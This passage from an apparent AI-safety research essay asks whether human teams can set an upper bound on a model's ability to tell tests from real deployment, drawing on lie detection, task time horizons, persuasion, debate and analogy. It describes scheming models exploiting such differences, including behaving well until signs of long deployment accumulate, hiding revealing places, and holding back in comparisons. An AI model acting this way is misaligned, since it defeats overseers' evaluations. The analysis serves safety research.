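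Participants moved furthest from the AI's verdict when it labelled a speaker a liar with high confidence. Loconte and colleagues explain this partly by the social consequences of accusing someone and partly by overconfidence. Participants on average rated their own judgment slightly above the AI's, even with a detector that was right 89% of the time. Part of the pattern is probably arithmetic, because someone who ignores the AI and finds most speakers mildly believable will end up furthest from its most extreme verdicts of lying. Participants also received a flat £1.80, so they had no financial reason to follow the AI when it was more accurate. The result still fits an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, which Loconte and colleagues cite. In that experiment, a real classifier was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule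 its verdicts.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better performer of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss appeared in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), which include every discrimination task. Tasks where people created something showed an average gain of 0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

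Much depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
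| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suspect that people who are good at a task know when to overrule the AI, and people who are bad at it do not. If so, the assumption about aided people fails in the very case where a safety argument needs it. A developer gives the team a model because the model may weigh evidence better than the team does, but in that case the team is likely to waste its advice.

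Most of those experiments used AI systems that predate today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search the literature and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison, and results varied widely between experiments. The automated method may also have introduced errors, because people checked just 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses share almost no studies and support the same conclusion.

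A researcher can avoid the problem by not leaving the combination to the team. She can score the people's answers, the model's answers and their joint answers separately, and base the upper bound on the highest. She can also combine the answers by a fixed rule. If two observers make independent errors, the best weighted sum of their impressions has

> d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

This would give the student readers and GPT-4o in the Turing-test experiment a combined d′ of about 1.0 and an accuracy of 69%, compared with about 64% for either alone without bias. In practice, the gain would be smaller because their verdicts partly agreed. It is still worth measuring the combination directly, since neither separate score would have predicted the 90% result on the bird images.

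### A model with a library

Models can also get outside help. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave four language models access to the scientific literature on lying. They built a library for each of seven theories of deception, using 50 publications in all. For every statement, a search program picked the six most relevant passages from one library and gave them to the model. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

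The models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them, over 39,200 judgments of 700 statements. The passages lowered the share of statements that the models called truthful from 59.7% to 57.0%. The choice of theory affected that share much more. Models called 88.1% of statements truthful when they worked from Levine's truth-default theory, and 32.2% when they worked from one based on checkable details. Average accuracy for the seven theories ranged only from 50.9% to 58.8%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for deciding without evidence, but no further evidence about the statement.

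The experiment tested only whether extracts add anything to a summary, because the models without passages still received a summary of the theory's main principles. The models had no solved examples, and at least GPT-4o and Llama 3 were well behind the best models of 2026. A library of theory also can't confirm facts about a case, such as whether a speaker was in hospital last March. *Active Deception Detection* recommends fact-checking, among other methods, and that requires a search for information about the case. The result is weak evidence against the value of search in general, but it shows that a tool can change which answer a model tends to give without changing its accuracy.

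### Choosing what to examine

In all these Turing-test experiments, people asked the questions, and models either took part as witnesses or read the transcripts afterwards. The experiments therefore did not test a model that chooses its own questions, which is the most important case for evaluation awareness.

Griffin and his co-authors admit that the human-team proposal has the same gap. The people on the team choose what to examine before the classifier contributes anything, so any ability a model might have to identify where to look cannot guide the search.

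Repeating the sessions helps only if people look in different places. Suppose one file out of 500 reveals that the files are part of a test, and each team member has time to open 50. If twenty members choose files at random, there is an 88% chance that at least one finds it. If they all open the same 50 obvious files, the chance stays at 10%. Most judges in the Turing test resorted to small talk, which suggests that people left to themselves tend to try the same things.

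One way to narrow the gap is to have a model choose what to check and people do the checking. *AutoAnalysis* found that combinations of people and AI did better, relative to the stronger partner, when each handled separate parts of a task, though the result was exploratory and may have other causes. An already released model could list the places most worth checking, and the team would check them all, whether or not they found the list convincing. But a released model may lack the insight of the stronger model being tested, and the stronger model, if asked, might leave the most revealing places off its list.

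## Cases in which predictions from people can be checked against models

Models differ from people in training, memory and tools, so there are many reasons to expect their results to differ too. To learn how often they do, researchers need to measure both on the same tasks. They have done this for the difficulty of software tasks, for persuasion, and for debate as a way of leading a judge to the right answer.

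### Working time as a measure of difficulty

Models might be more likely to fail at tasks that take skilled people a long time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study for the research non-profit METR. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, took people a few seconds, and the longest took up to 30 hours.

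Professionals with an average of about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts at a set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues defined a task's length as the geometric mean time of the successful attempts, but estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves. Sixteen models then tried the tasks, usually eight times each. The logarithm of task length accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in the models' average success rate (R² ≈ 0.80).

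| Model | Tasks of 1 to 30 seconds | Tasks of 1 minute to 30 hours | Research tasks of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, first version | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 58% | 4% |

The time people took on each task ranked the tasks well by difficulty for models, but it could not show how difficult a task a given model could complete. GPT-4 completed 23% of the middle group of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 58%, although the human times were the same for both. METR has to run a model to find its "50% time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. For o3, this was about 110 minutes.

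The 80% figure is also high largely because the tasks vary so widely in length. From one second to 30 hours is about 17 doublings, while from 2 to 30 minutes is only about four. If the tasks were spread evenly over the doublings, with the same trend and scatter throughout, human time would account for only about 18% of the variation among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. It could very reliably separate a ten-second task from a ten-hour one and still be little help in choosing between a five-minute task and a twenty-minute one.

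The actual relation between human time and difficulty seems to be even weaker in that range. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's enlarged collection of 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty rose almost evenly over most of the times studied, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

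Nguyen and Fithian also found that a model's repeated runs on the same task agreed more often than the task's length would predict. All the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted from human time alone. Something other than length evidently makes particular tasks easy or hard for particular models.

### Which people and which tasks

The prediction also depends on whose time the experimenter measures. METR took a few real issues from one of its own programs and compared how long they took the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the models failed at it in about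 30 attempts.

The people who knew the program best were a worse guide to the models' performance than the contractors were, probably because the models and the contractors were both new to the program. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* accordingly compares the measure to what a new hire or a remote contractor could do. But the resemblance is only partial, because the contractors often did not know the tools, whereas the models knew the tools and struggled with the wider context of the program.

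Some tasks are harder for models than others of the same length. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" features, such as a limited resource or an environment that changes by itself. Each additional feature lowered the models' success rate by about 8 percentage points, after adjusting for length. They acknowledge choosing features they expected to be difficult for the models of the time, which may exaggerate the effect.

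Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ in difficulty for AI, depending on the field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and reasoning. METR (2026) estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points to simple spatial puzzles that people solve quickly and AI does not, and to jobs where the reverse is true. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time people took was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

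Substitutes for the time a person needs to do a task can fail to predict whether models succeed, even where the time itself might predict it. In METR's comparison, the length of a video barely predicted whether models could answer questions about it. A person can skip through an hour-long video in a few minutes, so its length may not reflect the time a person needs to answer. The price of a freelance programming job did not predict o1's success either, and METR could not explain why.

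Measurements from people are scarcest for the long tasks that matter most for current models. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no timed human attempts. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty, partly because METR had too few long tasks. New studies of people are slow and expensive, so *BRIDGE* (2026) instead uses models' results to predict how long people would need.

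METR's treatment of human failure matters for arguments from analogy. People failed in 272 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks, and METR excluded those attempts when estimating how long the tasks take people. Many of these people lacked the right expertise or gave up, and the payment scheme rewarded them for moving on quickly to tasks where they could earn more. If METR had scored the professionals as it scored models, their time horizon would have been about 1.5 hours, even though they could earn money for working up to eight hours on a task. Taken literally, that figure would put them behind o3. Kwa and colleagues consider it artificially low, so their method's success depends on counting what people managed to do and excluding their failures.

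### Expert persuaders and AI

A developer could have mistaken the performance of expert persuaders for the upper limit of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in an online study to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Participants then discussed the proposal by text with a persuader, either a person or one of several leading models, and rated it again. The experimenters did not tell them which kind of persuader they had. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

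The experimenters gave the human side several advantages. They recruited 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 as well as a bonus for each conversation. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

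| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

A developer who had taken the coached debaters' 9.7 points as an upper bound would have set the bound about four points too low. A wider search for talented persuaders would probably not have raised the bound enough, because Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each persuader in the first two studies, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the average for AI.

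The experts seem mainly to have lacked speed. Debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore made some of the models write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. With these limits, the AI and the coached debaters differed in persuasiveness by 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Removing the limits made the AI 4.2 points more persuasive, a larger difference than the 3.6 points between elite debaters and random online workers.

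Under matched conditions, expert performance predicted the models' performance almost exactly. It was not an upper bound on what the models could do, because the matched conditions limited the models and nobody would impose those conditions in real use. More time might have helped the experts, but they could hardly have sent five times as many words while the other person waited.

Another finding did carry over from people to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the factual claims in each conversation. Among the human groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in their average effect, compared with 90% among the groups of AI conversations. A researcher who had studied only people could have combined this pattern with the speed at which models write and predicted that models would be more persuasive than people. That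 prediction would have been an extrapolation, since the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed AI only 12. The groups also differed in other ways, and the experiment changed length and delay together, so it does not prove that the claims themselves caused the persuasion.

In a separate study, the AI also raised more in donations than the canvassers did. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised funds for seven years. Canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence. Nobody could have safely predicted this result from the one on attitudes, because earlier research had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at moving people to political action.

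When the experimenters contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's lead over people had shrunk to 1.5 points. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may do better face to face or with somebody who already trusts them.

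### People as stand-ins for debating models

Researchers studying debate deliberately used people in place of models that did not yet exist. In a debate, two debaters defend different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, which would let a person get true answers from AI systems that know more than she does.

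Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that the models of the time were too primitive to debate most interesting questions. They proposed using human debaters first to learn how best to run a debate, then applying the lessons to models. OpenAI's summary of the proposal, which has the same title, describes these experiments as needing no machine learning. They involve less substitution than the human-team proposal because only the debaters stand in for models, while the judge is a person in both the experiment and the intended use.

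*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in debate with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous term and decide what it meant only after hearing the reply. Cross-examination prevents this. They also found that a dishonest debater can often construct a long argument containing a fatal error that is very hard to find. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for them.

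Suppose such an argument has 100 steps and the honest debater is 99% sure of each one. If errors are independent, she should think there is a 63% chance that at least one step is wrong. But she cannot name any step that she thinks is probably wrong, so she loses if the rules make her attack a particular step. If the judge lets her say only that there must be an error somewhere, dishonest debaters can say the same about long arguments that are sound.

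Later experiments with people were more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue about questions on a long story that the judge could not read. Judges reached the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from only one expert, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. The results with an AI debater suggested that as debaters become more skilled, debate works better and relying on a single expert works worse.

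The benefit reappeared when stronger models debated. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used the same kind of reading task. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates between models, compared with 60% without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested a wider range of tasks, with models as both debaters and judges. Debate helped where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On other tasks, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

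So the good result with people carried over to models, at least on similar tasks. But it gives little reassurance about obfuscated arguments, because a debater can often settle a question about a story by quoting a line from it. A debate about a long calculation or a large computer program leaves much more room to hide an error.

### Why a flaw transfers better than a clean result

Barnes and Christiano's human debaters exposed a flaw in debate by showing that a winning dishonest strategy exists. A dishonest model could use this strategy without resembling a person, since it only has to write an argument of that kind, and could even copy one from a person. Failure generally shows less than success in such experiments, because a model might find a strategy that never occurred to the human debaters.

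A flaw found in debates between people may not carry over to models, because a model that argues honestly might be much better than a person at finding the bad step in an argument. To predict that the flaw will persist with stronger debaters, one needs a reason to think that hiding an error will stay easier than finding it.

Theoretical work from the UK AI Security Institute examines debates that break a problem into smaller and smaller parts. It shows that under existing rules, a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little effort but forces the honest debater to solve a far harder problem. This imbalance remains even when both debaters are more capable. The work also proposes new rules that let an honest debater win with about as much effort as her opponent, provided the argument meets certain stability conditions. Experiments are needed to test whether real arguments meet those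 conditions.

The human experiments were therefore useful even without an exact match between people and models. Researchers learned from them what to look for, years before models could debate well, and theorists could then work out whether the problem depended on the debaters being human.

### Why these cases give no general success rate

In all three cases, patterns found in people carried over to models more than levels of performance did. Tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models, arguments with more claims are more persuasive whoever makes them, and errors buried in long arguments are hard to find. Only tests of models showed how long a task they can complete or how far they can shift an opinion. In persuasion, the experts' performance was a poor guide to the models' performance, even though the experts were highly skilled, well prepared and well paid.

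We can't estimate from these three cases how often people's results predict models' results. Even if all three were successes and a random sample of such predictions, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from 29% to 100%. The sample is not random, because researchers found these cases interesting enough to study at length. The cases are also hard to classify as successes or failures. For example, METR's human times predict which software tasks are harder for models, but not how many of them GPT-4 can do.

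The cases are also a poor match for telling a test from a deployment. METR chose tasks that at least one person had completed, whereas the human-team proposal needs a task that everybody fails. Working time also has no obvious counterpart in a discrimination task, where a participant can answer wrongly in a second. Persuaders have to change somebody's mind and debaters have to convince a judge, but neither has to work out where an item came from. The judge in a debate does choose between two answers, but the experiments used people as judges because the final system would too.

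Lie detection and the recognition of machine-written text are much closer to the task in question than software tasks are. On such tasks, people sometimes scored almost the same as the model and sometimes about 20 points lower, even when the tasks had the same name. To judge how far a human team's failure suggests that a model would also fail, a developer would learn more from a few discrimination tasks that both people and released models had attempted, in environments like her own, than from many software tasks.

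## Weighing an argument from analogy

A developer with few comparable cases has to rely mainly on the resemblance between the human team and the model, so she needs to know which similarities and differences matter. Researchers in other fields have the same problem. Toxicologists test chemicals on rats to learn what the chemicals do to people, and some physicists study flowing liquids to learn about black holes.

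### What makes a resemblance count

In an argument from analogy, researchers study one thing, the source, to draw a conclusion about another, the target. The source shares some known features with the target and has one further feature, so they infer that the target probably has that feature too. In the human-team proposal, the team is the source and the model is the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced terms for the parts of such an argument in 1921. The philosopher Mary Hesse later drew on them in her theory of analogies in science.

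| Term | Meaning | In the human-team argument |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Known similarities | Both can open files, run commands and question users |
| Negative analogy | Known differences | The model has read far more, and people feel time pass |
| Neutral analogy | Features of the source that the target may or may not share | People search without a model's skill at recognising sources, and the model may or may not use that skill to decide where to look |
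| Hypothetical analogy | The feature that researchers want to carry over | The team failed, so the model would fail |

Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences is not a sound way to weigh an analogy. The encyclopedia gives an example from Peter Achinstein: "has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "is congruent with" does for line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

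Hesse therefore required a causal connection between the known similarities and the feature in question, and no essential difference between source and target. According to the encyclopedia, both conditions are too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to metal points. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve and the thirteenth, yet his argument was reasonable. He also asked for an experiment to check it, but the developer of an untrusted model cannot safely run a comparable experiment. Whether a difference between source and target is essential depends on what one wants to infer.

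Paul Bartha's 2010 version keeps the core of Hesse's conditions. In the source, there must be a clear connection between the shared features and the result. There must also be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to block it. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so a mathematician might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would take the proof for rectangles, list its assumptions, and check whether any fail in three dimensions, rather than ask how much boxes look like rectangles.

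The human-team argument has no proof, so it depends on an explanation of why the team failed. If the environments contained no usable giveaway, a model would fail too, whatever its other abilities, as long as its own environments have no giveaways either. If there was a giveaway but the team never opened the right folder, the conclusion also requires that the model would not have opened it. The failure alone fits both explanations, so an experimenter should look for evidence of the reason. She could plant some obvious and some subtle giveaways in a few of the environments and count how many the team finds.

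### The extrapolator's circle

To rule out a critical difference, the experimenter needs to know how the model would go about the task, but that is what she hired the people to find out. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, Trott presents the problem as a dilemma. Researchers can't show that their substitute is suitable without testing the target, and once they have tested the target, they no longer need the substitute.

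It is a bad idea to assume that a substitute is suitable until somebody finds a relevant difference. As Trott notes, the easiest conclusions to justify would then be those about the things researchers understand least. A new model would be a better target than an old one only because nobody has had time to discover how it differs from people.

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing, in which researchers break a process into steps and compare the substitute with the target only at the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. Comparing late steps is especially useful if any earlier difference would show up there. *Models and mechanisms*, which also proposes this method, adds that an account of extrapolation must explain how the inference can hold even when the substitute and target differ in causally relevant ways.

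Steel's main example is aflatoxins, toxic compounds that cause cancer in rats but not in mice. No one could ethically feed them to people to see which animal is the better guide, so researchers compared how the three species process them. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified aflatoxins very effectively while rats and people did not, so rats were the better substitute. Human cells also showed more of a certain kind of DNA damage than rats did. Trott takes this to suggest that the effect in rats is a lower bound on the effect in people, although he notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rats were alive, which might explain the difference.

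LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, argue that animals are a good source of hypotheses about people but a poor way to test them. A good test requires no causally relevant differences between the animals and people, and only experiments on people could establish that. They warn against assuming that two bodies work alike because they do the same job. For example, humans, rats and pigs all break down phenol, but humans process 80% of it by a reaction with sulphate, rats process 45% this way, and pigs can hardly use this reaction at all.

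Even a long list of shared steps may not be enough, because the steps can interact, as LaFollette and Shanks point out. If a shared step depends on one that differs, it may produce a different result in each species. The human-team proposal has the same weakness. It compares searching and weighing separately, but a model's skill at weighing evidence might also guide its search.

LaFollette and Shanks's requirement is stricter than necessary for an upper bound. A developer can tolerate relevant differences as long as none of them favours the model. Steel's method can also expose a bad substitute without complete knowledge of the target, as it did with mice. However, biochemists understand in detail how the liver processes aflatoxins, while nobody has a comparable account of how a language model concludes that it is in a test. Trott expects the method to be harder to apply in the social sciences,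 where mechanisms are hard to identify and the systems may be less stable. Both problems apply to language models, whose mechanisms are also hard to identify and whose developers replace them every few months.

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* compares four strategies for applying findings from animals to people and concludes that a strategy is more reliable the more directly it establishes that the mechanisms match. Each strategy has a counterpart for language models.

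| Strategy | Evidence about people and models |
|---|---|
| Enumerative induction (generalising from past cases) | People and models have scored alike on earlier tasks |
| Phylogenetic reasoning (arguing from common descent) | Models learned from human writing |
| Robustness reasoning (looking for agreement between different sources) | People, classifiers and older models all fail at the task |
| Comparative process tracing | People and models search in the same places and weigh the same evidence alike |

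Little evidence of the last kind exists, but it could be collected. An experimenter could pause a session, show the record to several people and to a released model, and ask each what they would examine next. If the model often listed revealing places that none of the people mentioned, the experimenter would have found a critical difference without letting the model take any actions.

### How close is close enough

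Griffin and his co-authors argue that the human exercise does not have to resemble the model's situation very closely. Differences between evaluations and deployments are crucial because a scheming model has a reason to look for them and can exploit any that it finds. The model never sees the human exercise and gains nothing from a flaw in it, so differences between the exercise and the model's own situation are not under adversarial pressure. According to the proposal, most of these differences only add noise to the estimate, and others give the people an advantage, which makes the upper bound looser but keeps it safe.

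This answers the worry that any small mismatch could invalidate the comparison, because accidental differences are less likely to be harmful than ones an opponent has chosen to cause harm. But the argument doesn't take enough account of noise. If the builders are in a hurry, each imitation environment may end up with its own irrelevant quirks, which make the real signs harder to see. An unbiased observer with a d′ of 1 is right 69% of the time, but if the quirks double the variance of her impressions, her d′ falls to 0.71 and her accuracy to 64%. More trials would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low. Noise of this kind can therefore push an upper bound below the model's true ability.

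Designers are supposed to repair every fault the team finds and then repeat the exercise, but this also selects for faults that people don't notice. After enough rounds, the team will fail because only those faults remain, whether or not a model could still notice them. A team's failure in the tenth round is therefore weaker evidence than the same failure in the first. Repeated repairs would be harmless if people could find everything the model could, but nobody knows that in advance. Designers could reduce the problem by keeping one method of detection in reserve, such as a classifier, and never using its findings for repairs.

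A model can also benefit from a difference between the exercise and reality without knowing that the exercise took place. It only needs to find a clue in real deployment that the imitation deployment lacked. Griffin and his co-authors think the analogy's main weakness is that a model may have strategies, like this one, that people could not use in the exercise.

They have described one such case elsewhere, which they call the problem of time. A deployed model could look for signs that it has been in use for a while, such as dates later than any in its tests, news about its own release, or work that other copies of it did months ago. A harmful model could behave well until such signs accumulated. In an exercise that lasts two weeks and ends before the release, neither environment contains these signs, so even a perfect team could not find them. In Bartha's terms, this is a critical difference.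 Designers can add later dates and invented news to the evaluation, but they can only imitate the signs they think of.

### Whether the difficulty has only moved

A sceptic could say that the exercise just replaces one question with another that may be equally hard to answer. The developer wanted to know whether the model could recognise a test, and now she has to find out whether the people and their imitation environments are adequate substitutes.

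Physicists have had the same dispute about black holes. Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that black holes should give off radiation, but it would be far too faint to detect. Some physicists therefore study fluids that flow faster than sound travels through them. Sound cannot escape upstream from such a flow, much as light cannot escape from a black hole, and similar equations predict similar radiation in the form of sound.

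Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2018), in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments*, argue that detecting this radiation in a fluid cannot confirm that black holes radiate. The experiment can show that anything the equations describe accurately will radiate, but the argument has to assume that the equations describe black holes accurately, and nobody knows whether they do. By the same reasoning, a human team's failure cannot show that the model is no better than the team or that the model's task is no easier than the team's.

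Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, use probability theory to defend the experiments. They consider an assumption that both systems share, that physics at extremely high frequencies hardly affects the radiation. They prove that a successful experiment with a fluid raises the probability that the theory of black holes is right, provided that this assumption is neither certain nor ruled out and that it makes the theory of each system more likely to be right. Without a shared assumption, the result with the fluid would not change that probability, even if the two systems had similar equations.

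The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Dardashti and colleagues show what follows if a link exists, while Crowther and colleagues ask what reason there is to believe it does. For a human team, the link would be something like "people notice whatever this model would notice". A developer is in a much better position than a physicist to check the link, because she can test it on models that companies have already released, while physicists have no accessible black hole to test. Replacing the original question with one about the link is worthwhile if the new question is easier to investigate. For released models it clearly is, though the link may not hold for a new model.

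### Whom each difference favours

The table lists the main differences between people and models and considers each one by itself.

| Difference | Whom it favours | Upper bound on the model | Lower bound on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training:** the model has read far more | Model | May be too low | Still valid |
| **Training:** people have practised with feedback or know recent news | People | Still valid | May be too high |
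| **Memory:** people remember earlier sessions, and the model starts afresh | People | Still valid | May be too high |
| **Memory:** the model keeps detailed notes from earlier sessions | Model | May be too low | Still valid |
| **Time:** people feel delays | People, though less so if the model can read a clock | Still valid | May be too high |
| **Tools:** only one side can search the web, run code or ask questions | Whoever has the tool | May be too low if the model has it | May be too high if people have it |
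| **Tools:** the model works faster and can make more attempts | Model | May be too low | Still valid |
| **Effort:** people are tired, bored or badly paid | Model | May be too low | Still valid |
| **Effort:** the model held back when experimenters compared it with people | Makes people look relatively stronger | May be too low | Still valid, but experimenters may wrongly reject it |

When people have an advantage over a language model, their failure can still set an upper bound on what the model can do, but their success may be uninformative. A single advantage for the model is enough to put that upper bound in doubt, however many advantages the people have. For example, a team may have a better memory, more recent knowledge and a sense of time, but still not recognise that a language model wrote a colleague's emails. If the emails are the only giveaway, none of those advantages will help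 the team, while a model might recognise the writing.

### What a failure is worth in numbers

An invented example shows how much a team's failure should change a developer's mind. The developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance the model can do the task. If the model can't do it, the team would fail 90% of the time. If it can, the team would fail 40% of the time, because people sometimes miss what the model would notice.

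Out of 200 such cases, the model can do the task in 100. People fail in 40 of those and in 90 of the other 100, for a total of 130 failures. The model can do the task in 40 of those 130 cases, so the team's failure lowers the probability that the model can do it from 50% to 31%. If people failed only 10% of the time when the model can do the task, the team's failure would lower the probability to 10%.

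| | People fail 40% of the time when the model can do the task | People fail 10% of the time when the model can do the task |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model can, after people fail | 31% | 10% |
| Chance that the model can, after people succeed | 86% | 90% |

How strongly a human failure counts as evidence that the model can't do a task depends on how much more often people fail when the model can't do it than when it can. LaFollette and Shanks use the same reasoning against a popular defence of animal testing. Defenders argue that every chemical definitely known to cause cancer in people also causes it in rats at high doses. But in one set of tests, rats also developed cancer from 19 out of 20 chemicals that were probably harmless to people. On those figures, a positive result in rats would raise a 50% suspicion that a chemical causes cancer in people to only 51%. A team that fails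 at almost every discrimination task is just as poor a guide to the model's abilities, since it would fail whatever the model could do.

The example also shows that some advantages for people are more useful than others. Suppose that half the time, independently of everything else, people have a clue that the model could never use, such as a suspicious delay. This halves both failure rates, to 45% and 20%. After a failure, the probability is still 31%, so the clue has not strengthened the upper bound. After a success, the probability is 59% instead of 86%. Practice with feedback is more useful because it helps people find clues that the model could use too. It mainly reduces the 40% failure rate, so a developer who wants to get from 31% to 10% should spend her money on this kind of help.

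### Where the numbers could come from

The 40% and the 90% should be estimated by testing released models. An experimenter could build many pairs of environments and test whether a released model and people can tell each pair apart. The pairs that the model can distinguish would show how often people fail when a model succeeds, and the other pairs would show how often they fail when the model also fails. If people failed on 8 of the 20 pairs that the model could distinguish, the first estimate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. Even if the 90% were exactly right, the probability after a human failure could then be from about 18% to 42%.

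These estimates will be too favourable if the new model detects things that the released model missed. They also assume that the released model performed as well as it could. Checking with planted giveaways takes less work, but it mostly measures whether people can find clues that other people thought of.

The starting point of 50% needs evidence as well. O'Brien cites work by OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic in which leading models could already tell evaluations from real use with high reliability. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined the internal states of 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness scales with model size according to a power law. That suggests a higher starting point for a larger model, although a model may not act on the information in its internal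 states. Both findings also concern earlier evaluations, and a developer may have made hers more realistic since.

| Starting probability that the model can do the task | After a failure, if people miss 40% | After a failure, if people miss 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 31% | 10% |
| 80% | 64% | 31% |

A developer who starts at 80% therefore needs the better team to get down to 31%, which someone who starts at 50% can reach with the weaker team.

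Hiring more teams helps less than one might expect, because people share blind spots. Suppose that in 30% of the cases where the model can do the task, it relies on clues that no person would notice. In the other 70% of those cases, each team has an 80% chance of finding the clues. For simplicity, suppose also that people always fail when the model can't do the task.

| Teams that have failed | Chance that the model can do the task | The same chance if the teams shared no blind spots |
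|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 25% | 16% |
| 3 | 23% | 8% |
| Any larger number | Never below 23% | Approaches 0% |

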